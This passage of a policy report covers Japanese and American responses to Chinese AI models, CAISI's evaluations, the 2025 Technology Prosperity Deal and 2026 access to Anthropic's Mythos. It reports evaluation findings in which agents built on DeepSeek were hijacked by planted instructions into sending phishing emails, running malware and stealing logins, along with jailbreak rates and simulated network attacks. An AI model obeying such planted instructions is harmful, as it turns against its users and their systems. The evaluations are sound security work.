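American agencies mostly did not ask for advice first. In January 2025 the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", at work or privately, because of security and ethical concerns, according to a CNBC report quoted by investingLive. Bureaus of the Commerce Department then banned it on government devices. One email told staff not to download or view its apps and websites, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The bureaus imposed the ban as a precaution, without results from CAISI, which belongs to the same department and did not publish its first evaluation of DeepSeek until that September.

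US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed a bill to restrict DeepSeek across the federal government, according to SC Media's *DeepSeek prohibited across US Commerce Department bureaus*. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Department of Defense to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

A ban on government devices does not affect private companies. An insurer in Ohio could still download and run R1, just as the company in Osaka could.

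### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models, and CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

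The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. GPT-5 mini matched DeepSeek's performance at a 35% lower cost on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether planted instructions could hijack AI agents. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

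CAISI also tested political content. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Japanese officials could hardly adopt that conclusion, because American models are also foreign to Japan.

### Problems with the comparison

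The choice of American models matters a great deal. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, which customers can reach only through a company's service. A business that wants to keep its data on its own computers can't use them that way, so for such a business the relevant American rival was gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. In December 2025 CAISI published the scores side by side, along with those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI that the centre had evaluated in November:

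| Benchmark (% solved) | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
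| SMT 2025 (maths) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost only on hacking. Of the two models an insurer could run itself, DeepSeek's was therefore better for most of the work the insurer would want done, though this was not apparent from the September announcement.

CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on V3.1, especially in hacking and maths. This slightly understates the improvement, since the model gained almost 14 percentage points on one hacking benchmark, though nothing on the other, and slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of the maths tests.

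The hijacking result is hard to interpret because the announcement contains a ratio without the underlying rates. The same ratio could describe a model that follows planted instructions 12% of the time instead of 1%, which is a serious problem, or 0.12% of the time instead of 0.01%, which may be tolerable for some uses.

CAISI also tested only Chinese and American models. If a ministry in Tokyo were choosing between models from DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and a Japanese developer, CAISI's results would help it assess only DeepSeek's.

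CAISI's political test measures only agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, so it cannot show whether an American model leans towards Washington's. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages with an expanded set of questions. Its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI did not test the model in Japanese, and the large difference between Chinese and English means these results are not a reliable guide to its answers in Japanese.

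The security findings hold despite these weaknesses. The choice of comparison model can't account for a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. The problem is also in the model's weights, so the insurer would have the same problem running a copy on its own computers.

### Later Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations have since moved away from political content and towards hacking.

| Evaluation (date published) | Capability | Security and safeguards | Political content |
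|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 (September 2025) | Behind the best US model on almost all benchmarks | Easily hijacked and jailbroken | Tested |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Behind leading US models in hacking and software | No results | Tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | About eight months behind | No results | No results |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Level with a US model from December 2025 | Mixed | No results |
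| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Hacking only; well behind the best US models | Did not stop attack tasks | No results |

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

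CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The two sets of results differ mainly because of the tests used. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private result is probably the better guide to ability. But because PortBench is private, J-AISI can't check it. CAISI did commit to its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's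 published scores to make sure it was running the model correctly.

The finding on cost had reversed, with V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that were much weaker than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or much more expensive per token. Excluding the expensive models made the comparison harder for DeepSeek.

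Security results also changed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, released that June. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, choosing the best for each situation, and none succeeded. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks eventually hijacked the model, but it needed more attempts than with other open-weight models. A Japanese official relying on the September 2025 results would therefore misjudge this model's resistance to hijacking.

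GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were patchier. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, while the American models had the extra filters that their developers add for the public, so Z.ai's own service might have performed differently. The downloaded version is the relevant one for criminal misuse, though, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the safeguards.

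CAISI tested Kimi K3, also from July 2026, together with the British institute. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the program, but the best American models did so on 20. Still, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it a way in. Many Japanese hospitals and suppliers would have systems like these.

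J-AISI did not take part in this evaluation. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, so lack of access can't be the reason. The British institute had more staff and had already built its own simulated networks.

Chinese developers have kept their lead among open-weight models since then. Moonshot's next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, topped an independent ranking of such models in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

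### The accusation of distillation

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, a developer might ask Claude a million programming questions and train its own model on the answers. The agencies accepted that the technique is legitimate but accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using it on a huge scale in breach of American companies' terms.

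According to the agencies, the six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They advised American companies to look for suspicious usage patterns, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

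The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train later versions, but not the original R1 that unsettled markets in January.

The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites two people familiar with Chinese developers who described it as one factor among several. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, said American companies distil models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

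The agencies want allied nations to share information as part of a coordinated response, but no ally signed the advisory. Japan has signed other advisories, including a September 2023 warning about BlackTech, a hacking group linked to China, which its police agency and cybersecurity centre issued with the same three American agencies. Japan had less reason to sign in 2026 because the alleged victims of distillation are American companies, whereas BlackTech had broken into Japanese networks.

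### Japanese products built on Chinese weights

Some Japanese developers build on Chinese models. The internet company CyberAgent released a Japanese version of a DeepSeek model in January 2025, within days of R1's release. Its name, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-Japanese, refers to two Chinese models because DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's Qwen. ELYZA, a Tokyo company owned by the telecommunications group KDDI, later released a reasoning model based on Qwen. Both are established companies that were open about using Chinese models, though two examples are too few to show how common the practice is.

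Companies adapt open-weight models because training a large model from scratch costs far more, and because adapting one lets them keep their customers' data in Japan. Keeping the data there resolves the privacy regulator's concern about DeepSeek's servers, but developers still have to test for weak safeguards and political slant and correct them through training.

If the US government restricted distilled models instead of only warning about them, a Japanese product built on Kimi K3 might become hard to sell in the United States, even though its maker had not distilled any models itself.

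### Parallel caution

The two governments have mostly acted separately, and for different reasons. Japan's first notices concerned personal data and Chinese law. They came out almost eight months before CAISI had any results to share, so they could not have been based on American findings. The early American bans also came before those findings, but they were stricter than Japan's notices and had more to do with the security of government systems than with citizens' privacy.

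A common policy would be easiest on model security, because a hijacked agent can do the same damage in Japan as in the United States. J-AISI could run its own tests on the same weights and add Japanese, which CAISI left out of its political test. Britain has so far been the United States' partner in published work of this kind.

Industrial rivalry divides the two governments more. The US government wants allies to buy American AI instead of Chinese AI. Japan wants to avoid depending too heavily on any one country, as its second AI Basic Plan makes clear. Free Chinese model weights give Japanese developers an alternative to American suppliers. A joint campaign against those weights would protect American companies first and could leave Japanese companies with fewer choices.

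In November 2026 Japan, the United States, Britain and others moved jointly to strengthen the security of AI supply chains, Nippon.com reported in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). Supply-chain security can include checking where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. Japan can support such checks for every supplier without endorsing Washington's case against the six Chinese companies.

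## The AI provisions of the 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal

Japan and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025, during President Trump's trip to Asia. In it, they promised to protect AI supply chains, a year before the joint step of November 2026. The five-page memorandum of cooperation covers AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, telecommunications, fusion energy and space. It lists eight plans for joint work on AI, one of which gives the partnership between CAISI and J-AISI a new purpose.

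Kimi Onoda, then Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*. Neither J-AISI, which belongs to a public agency under METI, nor CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, was a party. The promise about the institutes therefore came from offices that do not run them day to day.

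### What the AI clauses ask of each side

The memorandum's main verb is "intend", which diplomats use to describe plans without creating a duty. To create a duty, they would normally write "shall". The governments "intend to collaborate closely" on AI, and each of the eight plans begins with a verb such as "driving", "advancing", "promoting" or "partnering". None of the plans has a deadline, a target or a named official, and the governments could fulfil some of them by holding a few meetings.

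The governments intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" that help people adopt AI technology led by the two countries, but they did not define "pro-innovation". Japan's AI Promotion Act clearly fits the term, but it is less clear whether the penalties that a Japanese working group proposed in November 2026 do. American officials could argue that penalties discourage companies from offering new models in Japan. Japanese officials could reply that a company would be penalized only after withholding a report or defying an order. Both sides could cite the memorandum, but it would not settle the argument.

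The governments also intend to promote exports "across the full stack" of Japanese and American AI, from infrastructure and hardware to models, software, applications and related standards. A hospital in Vietnam might, for example, buy a Japanese care robot controlled by an American model that runs on American chips. In *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, a client note from the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, Heidlage and Ngiow call such joint export promotion the Trump administration's core objective. The clause names Japanese products alongside American ones but does not reserve any part of a sale for them. The frontier model in such a package would almost certainly be American.

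The two governments want to promote sales to friendly countries while keeping sensitive technology from others. They intend to partner on "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures", strengthen those measures and make AI supply chains more resilient. The memorandum does not define these measures, but they are probably mainly export controls, such as limits on selling advanced chips and the machines that make them. The clause does not name China, but it could cost Japanese companies money because Japan is a major producer of chipmaking equipment and China is a large customer.

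The memorandum covers research security under a separate heading from AI. The two governments intend to identify and reduce threats to research, help universities and companies protect themselves, and share similarly strict practices with allies. In an AI laboratory, this could mean checking whether a visiting researcher has undisclosed foreign funding, or limiting who can copy the weights of an unpublished model. The memorandum leaves the choice of checks to each country.

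In the plan closest to the 2024 crosswalk, the two governments intend to promote mutual understanding of each other's AI guidelines and frameworks, "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable to encourage interoperability". Harmonising practices would go further than comparing definitions. If both governments recommended the same record of test results, the Osaka company that sells a model for checking insurance claims could write one record for its customers in both countries. But the words "as applicable" allow either government to decide that a practice does not apply to it.

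Under the other plans, Japanese and American funding bodies would support work on AI for science and industry. The governments would cooperate on supercomputers, semiconductors and quantum computing, and would promote education and technology for children.

### A new purpose for the two institutes

In the clause on CAISI and J-AISI, the governments intend to work on "advancing and refocusing" the partnership around a shared mission "to promote AI innovation by fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". Security and trustworthiness are therefore a means to innovation. The institutes are to work towards best practices in metrology, the science of measurement, and help develop industry standards. They are also to improve understanding of advanced AI models and sector-specific applications "to drive continued AI adoption".

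Metrology is useful here because differences in test settings can shift a model's scores, as they did in the International Network's pilot exercise. An agreed practice for these settings would let J-AISI compare its results with CAISI's. The work on sectors also suits J-AISI, which already runs groups on healthcare and robotics.

The memorandum comes closest to oversight of frontier AI in its reference to advanced models. "Improving understanding" is broad enough to cover either joint testing or a seminar. The clause does not mention testing before release or require CAISI to share what it learns from American developers. The White House summary, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*, limits the institutes' partnership to "metrology and standards innovation" and omits advanced models.

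In the April 2024 summit texts, the two governments promised to collaborate on standards, methods and evaluations "for AI safety", and mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process. The October 2025 memorandum does not mention the Hiroshima process or use the words "evaluations" or "risk", and it refers to AI safety only in J-AISI's name. It focuses instead on exports, adoption, metrology and "pro-innovation" policy. Both years' texts include interoperability, so Japanese officials could continue comparing guidelines without asking for a new mandate.

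The change in wording matters less than it would in a treaty, since neither text obliged anyone to test a model, but it could still affect what officials propose. A J-AISI engineer who wants to study with CAISI whether a model can help build a weapon now has to present the project as a contribution to measurement or to trust in AI, which is possible but harder than it would be for a project on factory robots.

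### Legal force, money and duration

The memorandum creates no rights or obligations under Japanese, American or international law, and does not change existing agreements between the two governments. It also commits neither government to spend money. If J-AISI needed two more engineers for joint work on measurement, for example, Japan would have to pay for them from another budget.

The memorandum took effect on signature and has no end date. The two governments can change it by a joint written decision. Either can leave by giving written notice, and if they cannot agree on an end date, the memorandum lapses 180 days after that notice. It has no review clause, so officials do not have to report on their work at set times, and a government that loses interest in one of the plans can let it drop.

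In *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025), Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, who formerly worked on international science policy at the White House and the State Department, said that such memoranda resemble the non-binding statements on quantum cooperation from the first Trump and Biden administrations. Donovan thought the deals could lead to significant collaboration with enough support. But new projects might have to go through each country's full proposal and review process, which could take years. McKenzie also noted that earlier in 2025 the State Department had closed the office that negotiated and oversaw its scientific agreements, leaving fewer specialists to follow up on the deal.

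### How Japan's deal differs from South Korea's and Britain's

The United States signed a similar memorandum with South Korea in the same week, and had signed one with the United Kingdom in September. McKenzie describes the two Asian deals as very similar to the British one, and Heidlage and Ngiow call the Japanese and Korean texts nearly identical in structure and scope. Much of what Japan signed therefore came from an American template.

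| Subject | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| AI exports | Coordinated with the United States | Coordinated with the United States |
| National AI institute's work with CAISI | Refocused on measurement and standards | Refocused on measurement and standards |
| Rules for technology companies | "Pro-innovation" frameworks | The same, plus fewer burdens on companies and platforms and fewer barriers to data hosting |
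| AI-ready datasets | Not included | Included |
| Advanced manufacturing | Not mentioned explicitly | Included |
| Fusion energy | Included | Not included |
| Open and AI-assisted mobile networks | Included | Not included |

The White House summary uses the word "refocus" for both Asian institutes, so the word probably reflected CAISI's change of mission a few months earlier and was not a judgement on J-AISI's own work.

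The Korean additions on data hosting and platforms address American companies' complaints about Korean rules. Japan's text has no such item, which suggests that Washington had fewer objections to Japanese digital regulation at the time. Japan's additions mostly concern physical technology, such as its JT-60SA fusion test facility.

The Korean deal may go slightly further on AI safety than the Japanese one. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* lists safety standards among the Korean plans, whereas the Japanese memorandum refers only to industry standards and best practices. But a news summary is weak evidence for the exact wording, and The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'* describes the Korean AI section as joint work on innovation-friendly policy and full-stack exports, which largely fits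 the Japanese section too.

South Korea has gone further than Japan in organising the follow-up, agreeing with the United States to launch a working group to implement their deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal*. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported in October 2025 that Japan and the United States would set up a joint working group of government agencies, but their memorandum does not provide for one. There appears to be no public record of the Japan–US group's members, meetings or results.

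### The American case for bilateral deals

According to McKenzie, Kratsios said in Japan on the day of the signing, "We reject global governance of AI innovation", and added that the administration sought bilateral agreements like this one instead.

Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued more fully in New Delhi that February that AI governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs. He said that international efforts are often either symbolic or require countries to sacrifice self-determination, and that a focus on speculative risks protects large established companies and keeps poorer countries out of the AI economy. In his view, a country becomes sovereign in AI by quickly adopting the best technology available and keeping control of it at home. He offered American technology for this purpose through the American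 AI Exports Program, along with an initiative to integrate partner countries' companies into the American stack.

A bilateral agreement can be faster and more specific than a multilateral one. Japan and the United States completed their crosswalk within months, while an international standard takes years, and a text negotiated among dozens of governments tends to include only what none of them opposes. A bilateral deal could also cover information that a large group would not share, such as results from an unreleased model. But the Technology Prosperity Deal does not use this advantage, since its clause on the institutes could have appeared almost unchanged in a multilateral statement.

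Kratsios's account of sovereignty also serves the interests of American sellers. A Japanese ministry that runs an American model in a Japanese data centre controls its own data but still depends on an American company for the next version. The Japanese government wants to limit that dependence.

The United States still joins some multilateral agreements. It signed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit, alongside 91 countries and international organisations, including China and all the other G7 members, although it had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit in Paris, as Brookings noted. In September 2026 Kratsios urged the G20 to adopt lighter AI rules, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. The administration seems to object to central institutions and binding rules but not to meetings where it can argue against them.

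Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure, fits this pattern. Japan was one of seven countries that signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2026). At the group's June summit, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a separate declaration on AI and again rejected a global governance framework, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. Governments that signed the AI declaration committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

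Japanese officials have described their cooperation with Washington in less ideological terms. J-AISI has cited the memorandum's promise of work on industry standards, while the government's second AI Basic Plan places exchanges with CAISI on evaluation within the International Network. Jiji Press reported that the plan's draft also included support for technology to detect AI-generated content. Japan thus treats the deal as one of several channels and uses the others for subjects the deal leaves out.

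Kratsios's position may leave Japan more room to regulate than the slogan suggests. In New Delhi, he said that both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks were necessary to earn the public's trust. Japanese officials could quote this in defence of their planned penalties. However, he prefers rules for particular uses and sectors, such as medicine or banking. The Japanese working group proposes rules for the most capable models whatever their use, so the two governments may still disagree.

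### What followed in 2026

The follow-up to the deal has included substantial work on science but very little on AI oversight. In *US-Japan* (2026), a submission made before Trump and Prime Minister Takaichi met in Washington in March 2026, the American software trade group BSA asked the two governments for a technology agreement that would reinforce their leadership in secure AI and encourage interoperable approaches to risk.

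The White House fact sheet on the March meeting mentions the Technology Prosperity Deal only once, in connection with biotechnology and pharmaceutical supply chains. It does not mention CAISI or J-AISI. It describes two new agreements on AI for science. One is a statement of intent between the US Department of Energy and Japan's science ministry, covering AI, supercomputing and quantum technology. In the other, Argonne National Laboratory, RIKEN, Fujitsu and the chip maker NVIDIA agreed to work on new computing designs. RIKEN also supports J-AISI, but the fact sheet does not connect this work with model testing.

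In June, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* announced funding for a joint programme with two Japanese ministries, one of them METI. The partnership made Japan the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in scientific research. By October the partners had launched 11 joint teams from 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese research institutions to work on subjects such as fusion, new materials and autonomous laboratories.

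Kratsios reviewed the first year of the deal with Japan's new science minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, in Kyoto on 4 October 2026. IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026) describes their joint statement in detail. The governments committed to "enhanced dialogue" on AI, to working towards best practices for industry standards, and to promoting trusted AI and a "pro-innovation regulatory environment" across the Indo-Pacific. The statement refers to AI as super intelligence, the American government's new term for it. The United States reaffirmed a $20 million commitment from the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, and Japan said it intended to match that amount.

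The statement's most specific new AI plan is for "physical SI", which combines American models with Japanese robots, hardware and industrial data. The governments plan exchanges, joint research, competitions and a supply chain map. For example, a Japanese robot maker could use factory data to adapt an American model for assembling car parts. Japan has a stronger bargaining position here than in model testing, because American developers need data and machines that Japanese companies own. Physical SI would also raise safety questions that J-AISI already studies, such as how much an operator should trust a robot.

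IANS does not mention either institute in its account of the statement. The governments may have counted the institutes' work under the dialogue on standards. More than 13 months after the signing, neither CAISI nor J-AISI appears to have published a joint test, standard, guide or comparison under the memorandum, and the two governments have not published a new crosswalk.

The deal's influence on the scientific projects is also uncertain. The Department of Energy and the Japanese ministries had their own reasons for working together, and the deal, a non-binding memorandum without funding, did not pay for the $1 billion partnership. It probably helped by giving officials a political mandate and an occasion to announce results. On 2 October 2026, the governments extended their 1988 science agreement indefinitely, with revised protections for intellectual property. Donovan had read the 2025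 deal as a sign that they meant to renew the 1988 agreement.

On the day Kratsios and Furukawa met, IANS reported in *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) that the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan, had endorsed the "Kyoto Vision" on using AI to speed up scientific discovery. The countries also want to give researchers more access to advanced computers and to try new ways of funding science.

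### The San Francisco Declaration on supply chains

The memorandum's plans for protecting technology have led to more activity than its clause on the AI safety institutes, though among a larger group of countries. On 15 November 2026, Japan and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with eight other members of Pax Silica: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

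The signatories agreed on two kinds of assets to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile country a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems that AI supply chains rely on. The weights of an unreleased frontier model would probably count as sensitive technology, and a power grid that supplies a Japanese data centre as critical infrastructure.

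The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's protective policies. It also proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and AI security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The governments had China in mind, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, and the State Department released the text four days before a US–China summit in Shenzhen.

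Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but acknowledges that critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The new declaration could still be useful to Japan. A common list of sensitive technologies would show Japanese suppliers which of their products need protection in all ten countries, and would make it harder for competitors in other member countries to sell products that Japanese companies may not.

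It protects against thieves, saboteurs and hostile buyers. A frontier model could pass every check on its chips, its weights and the people who handled them, and still help a customer break into a hospital's network. Governments would most likely discuss that danger in the proposed group on AI security and resilience, where J-AISI and CAISI would be natural members. By early December 2026, three weeks after the signing, the five groups were still a proposal.

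## The 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models

American officials had been deciding for months who abroad could use the strongest American models when Japan and the United States promised in November 2026 to protect AI supply chains together. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for 18 days. Japan's government and some Japanese banks had obtained an earlier version of Mythos ten days before the ban, after weeks of asking. The two countries' finance ministers, not CAISI and J-AISI, had negotiated that access.

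### How Japan got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to Cabinet Office slides published by AISI Japan. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Because criminals could use that skill to break into the systems that banks would use it to repair, Anthropic at first offered the model to only about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Six days later, the British institute reported that Mythos was the first AI system to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack. The model also succeeded in almost three quarters of attempts at tasks that no model could do before April 2025, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026).

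Japan's response began in the financial sector. On 24 April Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister and minister for financial services, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho), the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the National Cybersecurity Office. They set up a working group that Katayama described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Katayama did not name J-AISI among the participants.

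Katayama argued that banks needed special attention because they are connected in real time, so an attack on one can quickly damage confidence in the rest. Almost everyone in Japan has an account, and many accounts are linked to public systems. The banks told Katayama that none of them could work out the scale of the threat alone. A reporter asked whether the group would try to restrict such AI. Katayama doubted that anyone could, because a future model might be as freely available as the Linux operating system.

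The banks needed access to Mythos to test their systems with it. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that they met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and that the American side signalled it would consider their request favourably. Bessent also told Katayama that the Japanese government and financial sector would have access within about two weeks, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript of 22 May. The US government made this promise before it had publicly claimed any power over who could use the private company's model.

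Anthropic had also been talking to Japan. Its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, met Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister who leads the governing party's work on cybersecurity, in Tokyo on 15 May. Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026) reports that Sellitto said the company hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's defence against cyberattacks. On 19 May, the G7 finance ministers agreed in Paris to exchange more information on models like Mythos, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026).

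Meanwhile, on 22 May, the Financial Services Agency asked banks to prepare without the model. It warned that AI might uncover many flaws in a short time and that suppliers might release many patches at once. It wanted senior managers to take charge and have staff ready to install the patches. Banks should also consider shutting systems down themselves if even thorough measures could not stop an attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026).

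The two weeks Bessent had mentioned passed without access. On 29 May Katayama said that two weeks sometimes turns into four, and speculated that the delay was due to Washington's unfinished work on an executive order and Anthropic's difficult relationship with the Department of War. President Trump had earlier told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company refused to give the department unrestricted access (Day, 2026, *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI*).

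OpenAI had no such dispute and reached Japan first. On 29 May its chief strategy officer told Katayama that some Japanese financial institutions would get GPT-5.5-Cyber, in coordination with the US government, according to the Financial Services Agency. J-AISI signed its own memorandum with OpenAI the same day. But Katayama explained why access to GPT-5.5 mattered by citing the British institute's finding that the model had passed a certain threshold. The full transcript, in Mondo Visione's *OpenAI* (2026), contains no reference to a J-AISI test. Katayama also said that, as she understood it, the American approach was to set a threshold for trustworthiness and admit the institutions that met it.

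Anthropic finally extended access to Mythos on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, and Katayama said Japan was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed the expansion to "like-minded nations", while Taira wanted access extended further. Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, including electricity and water, but the government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had received access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

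The government does not appear to have announced whether J-AISI was among the users. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, was presenting work on Japanese safety benchmarks at the time. In *JAI-Trust*, slides dated 21 May, Murakami (2026) listed deterring threats to national security among the institute's roles, but the Financial Services Agency and the National Cybersecurity Office did most of the visible work in this case.

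### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Japan received Mythos, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeded a classified threshold. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

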